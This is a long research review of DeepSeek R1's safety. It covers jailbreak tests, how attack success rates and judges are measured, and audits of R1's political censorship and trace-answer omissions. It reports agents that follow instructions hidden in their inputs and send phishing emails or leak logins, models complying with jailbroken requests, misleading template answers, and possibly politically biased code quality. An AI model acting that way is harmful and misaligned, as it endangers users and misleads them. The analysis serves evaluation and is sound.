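The findings that have been repeated on other models concern what a researcher can do to a model or read from its activations. These are the safest to generalise from the distilled models, because they hold for models from different developers and with different training. Findings about how a behaviour arose are much less safe to generalise, because imitation and reinforcement learning seem to draw on the base model in different ways.

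None of the four 2026 studies in this section tested the full R1. A finding that holds for Olmo 3 and Qwen3 could still need adjustment for R1, as Goodfire's finding needed a change in the timing of steering.

OLMo 3 would be a better choice than another distill for testing the findings that haven't been rerun on other models. Researchers could look for the backtracking direction before mid-training, when the model almost never wrote "wait", and track it through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With the distills, they can compare only the starting model and the finished one.

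## Tests of R1 on harmful requests and jailbreaks

In 2025, several groups tested how readily the full R1 helps with dangerous requests. Some asked R1 directly, and others used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. Every group that used jailbreaks on R1 or R1-0528 found weak protection. But their headline figures of 86%, 94% and 100% measure different things. None of the tests shows that learning to reason made R1 less safe.

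### DeepSeek's own tests

The most detailed figures come from DeepSeek, which included a safety report in a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from discrimination to violations of privacy, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labelled each response unsafe, safe or rejected. "Safe" means the model gave a relevant answer and warned about the risks, while "rejected" covers bare refusals and responses that the service blocked. DeepSeek says these labels matched human judgement in more than 95% of the cases it sampled.

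For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek randomly combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and told the judge to watch for manipulation. The table gives percentages of all responses.

| Model | Unsafe, direct question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, direct question | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
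| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |

("Risk control" is an external filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service.)

Without that filter, jailbreaks raised the unsafe share by 60.7 percentage points for R1 and by 18.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. R1 was the only model in the test that rejected fewer requests with jailbreaks than without them. The figures for other companies' models reflect any external safeguards those companies use, so they are less comparable to the figures for R1 without its filter.

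DeepSeek says open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because local copies lack an external filter. The missing filter can't explain R1's result, since DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 36.4% without it.

On direct questions, R1 was less safe than DeepSeek-V3 only for some kinds of harm. It gave unsafe responses to 32.5% of questions about harmful behaviour, such as self-harm or threats, compared with 17.5% for V3. For illegal behaviour, the figures were 28.9% and 17.3%, while for discrimination the two models were level. The filter lowers R1's unsafe share for illegal behaviour to 6.6%, and DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles these questions exceptionally well is true only with the filter on.

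DeepSeek also tested the models on a total of 9,330 questions in 50 languages, again without jailbreaks. R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points and DeepSeek-V3 earned 75.3%. The scoring gives a refusal four points out of five, almost as many as a safe answer, so it hides differences in how often the models refuse.

### Harm in the trace and harm in the answer

A reasoning model can write something harmful in its trace and then refuse in its answer. DeepSeek's results on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, give some idea of how often this happens. DeepSeek scored R1 once with the trace visible and once with it hidden. It used GPT-4o as the judge because the benchmark's usual smaller judge had proved unreliable.

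Without the external filter, R1's safety score was 58.0% with the trace hidden and 35.0% with it visible. DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.0%. R1's trace therefore accounts for 23 of the 32 points between the two models, and its answers account for the other 9. The final stage of R1's training had penalised harmful content in both the trace and the answer, but evidently not enough to keep it out.

DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to its failure to refuse requests involving copyright, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". DeepSeek doesn't break the score down by type of request, so it isn't clear how much of the low score this explains. Copyright questions are a very small part of DeepSeek's own question set, so they can't account for the 85.9% in the jailbreak test.

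These figures apply to R1 but not to its distilled models, which did not go through that final stage of training. DeepSeek's safety tables don't include the distilled models.

### What the filter on DeepSeek's service adds

DeepSeek's filter first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 along with eleven safety standards, and DeepSeek-V3's verdict determines whether the service withdraws the response. One standard is compliance with local policies and laws, which could also affect answers to political questions.

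In the jailbreak test, the filter reduced R1's unsafe responses from 85.9% to 4.3%, almost entirely by blocking. The service rejected 87.3% of the requests, and the share of safe, relevant answers fell from 12.2% to 8.4%. The filter therefore stops most of R1's harmful output from reaching the user, but it doesn't make R1 itself respond more safely. On direct questions, the filter raised rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. All of these questions were on sensitive topics, so the figures don't show how often the filter blocks ordinary conversations.

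Downloaded copies of R1 lack this filter, but DeepSeek published the instructions for the review step and advises developers to build something similar. Companies that offer R1 to customers have good reasons to do so, but there is no reason for someone who wants harmful output to add a filter. DeepSeek also acknowledges that anyone with the weights can fine-tune R1 and weaken its refusals further.

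DeepSeek describes R1's own safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, where 25.2% of R1's responses and 22.0% of GPT-4o's were unsafe. Under jailbreaks, the figures were 85.9% for R1 and 30.4% for GPT-4o. The 85.9% is more credible because DeepSeek reported it despite having a commercial interest in making R1 look safe.

### The Cisco test of January 2025

The test that shaped R1's reputation came months before DeepSeek's safety report. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the results on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release (Fortune, 2025). Cisco drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and used an automated jailbreaking program to attack R1 with each one. An automatic check looked for refusals, and people verified the successes. All 50 attacks succeeded, for an attack success rate of 100%.

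The comparison models did better, but not all of them by much. Llama 3.1 reached 96%, according to Futurism, while Capacity gives 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for o1. Cisco's description of its method says the o1 model was o1-preview, an earlier version. SecurityWeek lists GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the other models tested.

The attacks succeeded on only two more of the 50 requests with R1 than with Llama 3.1. A 100% success rate on a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%. The test is good evidence that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not that it was easier to jailbreak than Llama 3.1.

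Cisco says in its post that the method resembles the one in AI Defense, a security product it sells, and recommends that companies buy third-party guardrails, so a 100% rate on a famous new model was very good advertising. This doesn't make the result wrong, and DeepSeek's own figures point the same way. But others can't repeat the test exactly, because the post doesn't state how many attempts the program had for each request or whether R1 ran behind DeepSeek's filter.

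How models rank could also depend on which attack is used. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek and GPT models on 510 HarmBench requests with seven attack methods. The DeepSeek models partly resisted some automated attacks, including a version of an attack Cisco's team had published earlier, but did worse against jailbreaks written by hand. GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent across methods.

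Marjanović and colleagues, academic researchers with no product to sell, also report that R1 was more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to produce harmful information. They used R1 to write jailbreaks that succeeded against other safety-trained models. This risk differs from the one Cisco measured, because a user could run R1 locally to attack a model that is itself well protected.

### The US government's evaluation

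CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528, the safest of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

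CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, some of the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails or passed on login details.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights and did not use the companies' services. That can hardly be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so CAISI probably compared R1-0528 without any external filter with closed models that had filters. The article also gives ranges for jailbroken requests of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models. If the American range includes gpt-oss,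 which has open weights like R1, the missing filter can't explain most of the gap.

CAISI has no product to sell, but it belongs to a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival. The evaluation responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and in CAISI's announcement the Commerce Secretary said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a reason to be careful with the framing and the choice of headline figures, but the jailbreak result agrees with what DeepSeek found for the original R1.

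### Why the rates differ

| Test | Requests | Set-up | R1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, direct questions | 1,120, in Chinese and English | No external filter | 25.2% | DeepSeek-V3 17.6% |
| DeepSeek, HarmBench answers | HarmBench | No external filter, trace hidden | 42.0% | DeepSeek-V3 33.0% |
| DeepSeek, jailbreaks | Its own questions with 2,232 templates | No external filter | 85.9% | DeepSeek-V3 36.4% |
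| Cisco | 50 from HarmBench | Automated attack, temperature 0 | 100% | Llama 3.1 96%, o1 26% |
| CAISI | Overtly malicious requests | Common jailbreak, local weights | 94% (R1-0528) | American models 8% |

The choice of requests alone makes a large difference to R1's measured rate of unsafe responses. R1 responded unsafely to 25.2% of DeepSeek's own questions and 42.0% of HarmBench requests, with the trace hidden and the same version of GPT-4o as the judge in both tests.

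How researchers count success matters as well. In its usual form, the attack success rate is

ASR = (requests with at least one successful attempt) / (all requests).

It counts requests, so a test that allows more attempts will tend to report a higher rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

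If each jailbreak attempt has a 5% chance of success, one attempt per request gives a success rate of 5%, while 50 independent attempts give 92%. Cisco counted a request as jailbroken if its program found any jailbreak that worked. DeepSeek counted each response separately, so a later success did not cancel out earlier failed attempts. DeepSeek's 85.9% for R1 is in this respect a stricter measure than Cisco's 100%.

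The judge can matter even more. In Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the main experiment tested eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 harmful requests. It used three judges:

- a keyword search that counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success,
- a classifier trained on human preferences,
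- Qwen3-30B, with instructions to rate how specific and convincing the response was.

Averaged over all attacks and models, the success rates under the three judges were 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%. For one attack, the rates were 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%, so it ranked first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 responses to this attack and found that 31 merely restated the request. They had no human labels for the full set of responses, so they can't say which judge was most accurate overall.

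DeepSeek's table shows how much this could affect R1's score. Under jailbreaks, GPT-4o labelled only 1.9% of R1's responses and 8.9% of DeepSeek-V3's as rejected. A judge that counted everything else as a success would have reported 98.1% for R1, close to Cisco's figure, and 91.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Most of the difference between the two models would have disappeared.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests without a jailbreak, and it refused all of them when asked once. When they asked each question 100 times at temperature 0.8, the keyword search counted at least one success for every request, and the Qwen3 judge counted at least one for half of them. Cisco sampled at temperature 0, which makes a test easier to repeat but can miss harmful responses that a model gives only occasionally. R1's rate was already 100%, so a higher temperature couldn't have raised it, but testing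 at temperature 0 may have made some of the other models look safer than they are in normal use.

They recommend that researchers define success explicitly, allow every model the same number of responses and validate the judge. DeepSeek's comparison of R1 and DeepSeek-V3 in its jailbreak test comes closest to this standard, because it used the same questions, templates and judge for both models and tested both without a filter. Its comparisons with and without the filter are sound for the same reason.

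Cisco's comparison with o1 and CAISI's with the American models show which products were easier to misuse in the form people could obtain them, but they don't separate the effects of the model's training from those of any external safeguards. The rates from these studies aren't comparable. For example, the drop from Cisco's 100% to CAISI's 94% doesn't show that DeepSeek's May update made R1 safer. Better evidence for that is CAISI's finding that R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested.

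### Whether reasoning training made R1 less safe

Cisco suggested that R1's training methods, including reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought reasoning and distillation, may have compromised its safety. Distillation is an unlikely cause, since DeepSeek made the distilled models from R1 and didn't distill R1 itself from a larger model. The rest of the claim is more plausible, because R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, yet DeepSeek and Marjanović et al. both found R1 less safe than V3.

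But the two models also differ in their safety training. R1 shared some of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data but not its reinforcement learning, and only the last 400 steps of R1's own reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. R1 may therefore be easier to jailbreak simply because DeepSeek put too little effort into preventing it.

Results for other models favour this explanation. Llama 3.1 had no comparable reasoning training and still failed 96% of Cisco's test. The reasoning model o1 had one of the lowest failure rates in that test and the lowest in DeepSeek's. OpenAI's external safeguards may account for part of o1's result. Even so, reasoning training doesn't seem to make a model easy to jailbreak when the developer also invests in safety.

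Reasoning could still have made R1's problem worse. The HarmBench scores show that R1 writes harmful material in its reasoning traces, which an ordinary chat model wouldn't produce. DeepSeek also warns that better reasoning can make a harmful plan more workable. An attack success rate doesn't measure this because it counts vague and detailed answers equally.

Testing R1's safety before and after each training stage would separate the two explanations. DeepSeek compared R1's intermediate versions on mathematics, coding and other capabilities, but didn't include a safety benchmark. Comparing the Llama-70B distill with its starting model would also separate them, because the starting model was already instruction-tuned. Any change in refusals between the two models must come from the distillation data, not from a lack of earlier tuning.

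### Tests of newer open models

In 2026, researchers ran similar tests on newer models, but none of them repeated the R1 experiments with the same requests and judge. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published in May covered only capabilities and cost.

The closest follow-up on a DeepSeek model came that same month from the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It refused every direct request. Under three kinds of jailbreak, it complied with 98–100% of requests in every area, and its answers were nearly as capable as its normal ones. One of the jailbreaks was already public. It had been written for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 and worked on V4-Pro unchanged.

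DeepSeek appears to have made its newer model much better at refusing direct requests without making it robust to jailbreaks. The improvement is hard to measure because these topics are more extreme than most of the 1,120 questions that DeepSeek asked R1. Struppek and colleagues also don't report how many requests they used or how they judged the responses.

These tests used DeepSeek's official API, which developers use to build the model into their own products. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the filter on the company's official services cut unsafe responses under jailbreaks to 4.3%. Either this filter doesn't cover the API or it failed against these attacks. Either way, developers who rely on DeepSeek's hosted model need their own safeguards, just as people who run the model locally do.

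Another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, did considerably better. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with DeepSeek V4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and American models on 30 malicious requests about hacking. For each model, CAISI chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and other models graded whether the responses complied fully. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with and without a jailbreak. Even the most effective jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed.

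CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open models it tested. GLM-5.2 reasons before it answers, so this is further evidence that a reasoning model can resist jailbreaks. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit without openly malicious wording, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

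CAISI again ran the Chinese models from their weights without an external filter and the closed American models with their filters. This time it explains that the setup is meant to match how people would use each model. It also measured how much relevant detail the responses contained, which partly solves the problem that a success rate alone doesn't distinguish empty answers from useful ones.

CAISI points out that jailbreak tests give only a lower limit on the risk from any open-weight model. People who run the weights themselves can remove the refusals altogether, for example by abliteration, which alters a model to suppress its tendency to refuse. Greater resistance to jailbreaks makes misuse harder for people who only write prompts, but does little to stop someone who can modify the model.

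## Audits of R1's political censorship

R1 is easy to jailbreak, yet it refuses or deflects many ordinary questions about Chinese politics. In DeepSeek's app, this could come from the company's external filter or from R1 itself. Local censorship means refusals or slanted answers that persist when someone runs the weights outside DeepSeek's service, without that filter.

Audits in 2025 found strong local censorship in R1, mostly stock answers that repeat the Chinese government's position. Their findings differ on how much of this censorship the distilled models share.

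### The belief that downloaded copies were uncensored

In February 2025, Mercer, Spillard and Martin wrote in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, an Alan Turing Institute paper, that the censorship "appears not to be present when the model is run locally". They were writing to a tight deadline and described no test of this claim.

The belief may have come from people who had tried the distills. Mercer and colleagues mention that anyone could run these smaller models at home, and that some people had put one on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. Few could run the full R1, which is far too large for an ordinary home computer. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., May 2025) showed that the full model censors heavily without DeepSeek's filter, while the distills hardly censor on the same prompts.

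### How *R1dacted* collected 10,030 prompts

Naseh and colleagues first tried an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful in a Chinese political setting. The researchers call refusals that most developers' models share "global censorship". They call refusals that reflect one developer's policies "local censorship", and R1's censorship is of this kind.

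To isolate it, they built their own collection in four steps:

1. They gathered 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, from an archive kept by the news organisation China Digital Times. With ChatGPT's help, they reduced the subjects to 96 categories and subcategories, including people, events and broader issues.
2. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about these subjects. The researchers added questions by real people, which they filtered out of two collections of about 85 million Twitter and Reddit posts each.
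3. They dropped every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct treated as unsafe.
4. They put the rest to R1 and kept only the prompts that it censored.

This left about 10,030 English prompts, 45.1% from Reddit, 44.6% from Twitter and 10.3% from GPT-4o. China's international affairs are the most common subject, and Taiwan and the Communist Party also come up often. The 1989 Tiananmen Square protests appear more often than any other event, and Xi Jinping appears more often than any other person.

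To measure how often R1 censors questions about China, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories and asked R1 all 2,880. They couldn't use the collection for this because they had discarded every question R1 answered. R1 censored every new question in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rates were 76.7% for the Dalai Lama, 73.3% for a category on smog and the Lei Yang case, and 66.7% for the Great Leap Forward.

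R1 censored a similar share of GPT-4o's original questions, at least 89%, since about 1,033 of the 1,164 ended up in the collection. Both figures are for questions that a language model wrote about subjects already known to be sensitive, so the rate for all questions people ask about China is presumably lower.

### Template answers, refusals and missing traces

R1's censored responses to these prompts take two forms. In 2.7% of cases, R1 refuses outright. Asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it apologised and described itself as a helpful and harmless assistant. In the other 97.3%, it gives a template answer, a stock statement that is positive about China, which an audit that counted only refusals would miss. Asked about the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely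 come under the Party's leadership.

In both forms, R1 opens its reasoning section, closes it without writing anything and goes straight to the answer. When Naseh and colleagues prompted R1 so that it reasoned first, it gave a full answer to 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts. For 202 of the remaining 215, it reasoned but still refused or gave a template answer.

Direct questions seem to trigger R1's censorship far more readily than sensitive text does. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise and translate the archived articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects.

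The language of the prompt also affects how often R1 censors its answers. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate all the prompts, and R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% only because the researchers selected prompts that R1 had censored in English, so these figures don't show that R1 censors more in English than in Chinese. The lower rates for Korean and Farsi are more informative, because if R1 had censored many of the English prompts only by chance, the Chinese rate would also have fallen well below 100%. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek put less emphasis on Korean and Farsi in training.

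### Comparing other models on R1's censored prompts

Naseh and colleagues then gave the same 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3, the distills and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

| Model | Template answer | Refusal | Censored after reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 2.7% | – | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.92% | 0.48% | – | 13.40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.23% | 0.30% |
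| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

(The other four distills fall between these two. For QwQ-32B, Naseh and colleagues report only clear refusals, of which there were 13.)

The table exaggerates the difference between R1 and the other models because the *R1dacted* collection includes only questions that R1 censors. It leaves out any question that DeepSeek-V3 censors and R1 answers. Suppose two models each censor 300 out of 1,000 questions, but have only 100 of those in common. On a test built from the first model's 300 questions, the first model censors 100% and the second 33%. A test built from the second model's 300 would reverse these rates, although the two models censor equally often across the 1,000 questions.

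The bias is probably too small to explain the whole gap. About 131 of GPT-4o's 1,164 questions are missing from the collection. If DeepSeek-V3 censored all of those, and the other 1,033 at its average rate of 13.4%, it would have censored 23% overall, while R1 censored at least 89%. This estimate assumes that DeepSeek-V3 treated GPT-4o's questions much like the Reddit and Twitter ones. Running DeepSeek-V3 on the 2,880 balanced questions would give a fairer comparison.

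### How much the distills inherit

By this test, each distill censored between 15 and 30 of the 10,030 prompts, and most of the censored prompts were about Tiananmen Square. The distills usually wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, before refusing.

Fine-tuning can pass on R1's censorship even when the training data contains only a few censored answers. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. When they tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan, the model trained with ten censored answers gave censored answers to 82% of them, and the model trained with 30 did so for 95.5%. When the ten added answers were identical refusals, the rate was 98.5%. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political subjects, and the model began to skip its reasoning on some science questions. Its mathematics and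 science scores did not decline steadily as the number of censored examples rose.

This experiment suggests where R1's censorship came from. DeepSeek fine-tuned both R1 and the distills on the same 800,000 samples. If many of those samples had contained censored answers, the distills should have learned to censor too. The remaining candidates are R1's base model and its final stage of reinforcement learning, which the distills never went through. The final stage seems the likelier source, since DeepSeek-V3 has the same base model and censored far fewer of these prompts. This reasoning assumes the distills are as free of censorship as *R1dacted* suggests, but another audit from the same month found censorship in one of them.

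### An automated search for forbidden topics

A fixed list of questions can find only the censorship that its author thought of. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that searches for refused topics without such a list. It works in rounds:

1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it list topics it would avoid.
2. It removes topics that are close in meaning to ones it already has.
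3. It has the model write six requests about each new topic and then respond to them. If the model fails at least half the time, by refusing either to write the request or to answer it, the topic counts as refused.
4. It uses a refused topic as the starting point for the next round.

The third step is essential, because a model that has to produce a list of forbidden topics may simply make some up.

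Rager and colleagues measured their search's coverage on Tulu-3-8B, an open model, because they could look up its refusals in its published safety training data, which covers 36 topics. According to the abstract, the search found 31 of the 36 within 1,000 prompts, but the detailed results add up to 30, which matches the 83% reported in the text. Asking Tulu directly what it refuses to discuss found 28 topics with fewer prompts, so the search gained only two on this model.

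The search was much more useful on R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which Rager and colleagues call "DeepSeek-R1-70B". Direct questions about the model's restrictions didn't reveal that it refuses topics sensitive to the Communist Party. The search found many such topics, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, protests, the political system and COVID-19. It also found subjects that an auditor of Chinese censorship might not have tried, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the content of internal meetings and criticism of companies. There is no published list of the model's refused topics to check these results against, so it is unknown how many the search missed.

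Llama-3.3-70B, the model that DeepSeek trained to make the distill, refused none of the China-related topics. This suggests that the distill's refusals came from DeepSeek's training data. Yet the same distill censored only 15 prompts in *R1dacted*.

Language could explain part of the conflict. The search used Chinese for any topic written in Chinese characters, as many of the distill's were, while Naseh and colleagues tested the distills only in English. The two studies also count refusals differently. The search marks a topic as refused if it gets at least three refusals out of six, and a refusal to write a request also counts. Testing the distill on *R1dacted*'s prompts in Chinese would be a simple way to check the language explanation.

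Rager and colleagues also examined the empty traces, which they call thought suppression. Half of the 300 responses they studied were refusals, and 96% of those had an empty trace. But only 60% of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. The other 40% were short harmless answers or longer ones that followed the Party's official line. The longer ones resemble the template answers in *R1dacted*, so an empty trace may indicate censorship more than 60% of the time.

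The missing reasoning doesn't seem to cause the refusals by itself. Rager and colleagues forced an empty trace on 100 harmless questions, and the distill refused only three. They also report that "Sorry" became more likely relative to "Okay" as the first word of the answer, based on a ratio of 3.43 between the two conditions. The ratio alone can't show this, because it would also exceed 1 if "Sorry" had started out less likely than "Okay" and then become even less likely.

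### What the trace contains and the answer leaves out

When R1 does reason about a sensitive topic, its answer may still leave out content from its reasoning trace. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for such omissions using 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive. Between February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui.

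They gave each response a relevance score:

relevance = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the trace) × 100.

If the trace contains four of the words that name the topic and the answer contains one, the score is 25. A score of 0 means R1 reasoned about the topic but never named it in its answer.

R1 scored 0 on 72 of the 646 topics, or about 11%, and on none of the comparison topics. These answers mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Topics about specific events were more likely to score 0 than general ones. Legal institutions, politics and history had the most censorship, while science and the environment had none. R1 gave no answer for 12 other topics.

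Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's API, so their results don't separate the model from its filter. The filter probably caused at least four of the 12 missing answers, since the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for those four. The 72 off-topic answers seem more likely to come from R1 itself, because a filter would probably block a response rather than replace it with a different one.

The score is also a crude measure of censorship. An answer can discuss an event without repeating the question's words, and a propaganda statement about Taiwan that mentions Taiwan gets a good score. Such statements are the main form of censorship in *R1dacted*, so Qiu and colleagues may have missed much of it.

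They misread *R1dacted* in believing that it found more censorship because it tested the distills, which might be under stricter moderation. In that study, the high rates were for the full R1, and the distills censored almost nothing. Differences in the prompts and in what counts as censorship are better explanations. In their tests, R1 also wrote a trace for every topic that got an answer from the API, whereas the censored responses in *R1dacted* had none. Perhaps the API made R1 reason each time, which would have reduced the censorship, as it did when Naseh and colleagues prompted R1 to reason.

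Qiu and colleagues next looked for words that R1 leaves out. They gave each trace to DeepSeek-V3 as a prompt and treated that model's output as the answer R1 should have given. "Transparency" appeared in DeepSeek-V3's output but not in R1's answer for 52 of the topics about specific events, and "government" did the same for 66 of the general topics. On general topics, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, both common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

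This part of the audit is much weaker. R1 writes its trace and answer as one continuous text, but Qiu and colleagues describe it as passing the trace to a separate base model that writes the answer. The words most often missing from R1's answers include "comment", "dimension", "objective" and "suggestion". DeepSeek-V3, a different model with its own tendencies, would use such words if it treated the trace as an essay to review. Some of the supposed omissions may therefore be unrelated to censorship.

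CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives more evidence that R1's answer can depart from its trace without any filter. The US cybersecurity company tested the full R1 from its weights and found that it refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 refused after producing a trace that included a note that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical task and a detailed plan.

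### Whether political terms make R1's code less secure

CrowdStrike's main claim, published in November 2025, is that such terms also make R1's code less secure. The company wrote 50 coding tasks and added an irrelevant description of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of this description and had a language model rate the security of the code. A person checked 85 of the ratings and found the model 91% accurate at recognising vulnerable code.

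CrowdStrike found that 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable when its prompts didn't describe what the code was for. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were vulnerable, an increase of 43% (CrowdStrike says almost 50%). The company also found that R1's code was significantly less secure when the prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs. R1-Distill-Llama-70B behaved similarly and was often more biased, which is more consistent with Rager and colleagues' findings on that model than with *R1dacted*'s.

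Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its worst cases. He pointed out that the company gave a rate for one very specific scenario but no overall rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet. CrowdStrike also had 121 versions to choose from, so the highest rates will be partly due to chance.

The Tibet example may also overstate the effect of the political term. In CrowdStrike's first results, from September 2025, 22.8% of DeepSeek's code for an industrial control system was flawed even without a political term, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. If CrowdStrike used the same set-up in November, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points, and mentioning a control system accounts for the rest of the rise. Each version of the description had 250 responses, so chance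 could easily produce a difference of 4.4 points.

The most striking figure from September was 42.1%, for a control system run by the Islamic State, but it is poor evidence of Chinese political bias because safety training in any country could make a model react to a terrorist organisation. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan among the other triggers.

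One independent attempt to replicate the result failed. *gersonkroiz's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each. Neither a five-point rating nor yes-or-no questions about specific vulnerabilities showed a noticeable difference. gersonkroiz acknowledges that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the people attempting the replication had no background in security.

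The test was also small. With 100 responses per condition, a standard significance test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 30% of the time. The failure therefore doesn't refute CrowdStrike's claim, but leaves it without independent support. The refusals for Falun Gong are better evidence of political bias because the difference from other models is so large.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. R1 might have learned to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with something negative, which might then affect its code. CrowdStrike's experiment doesn't test this explanation.

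### Audits of other models

Most of these methods will work on other models. The search by Rager and colleagues requires the researcher to write the start of the model's response (prefilling), which is always possible with open weights. They also ran the search on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, although most commercial APIs, including OpenAI's, don't allow prefilling.

By 2026 researchers were using questions about Chinese politics to test other techniques. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares features inside different models and identifies one for alignment with the Chinese government in Qwen3 and another in "Deepseek-R1". It uses 30 neutrally worded questions, on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Taiwan's status and press freedom, to measure how these features affect the answers.

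*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to detect deception by language models, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify answers about Chinese politics as truthful, deceptive or refused, and to score how deceptive each answer is from 0 to 100. The study leaves refusals out of the analysis. This method would suit R1 well, since most of its censored responses are misleading answers rather than refusals. But Haiku is given only the final answer, so it couldn't detect the omissions that Qiu and colleagues looked for, which show up only when the answer is compared with the trace.

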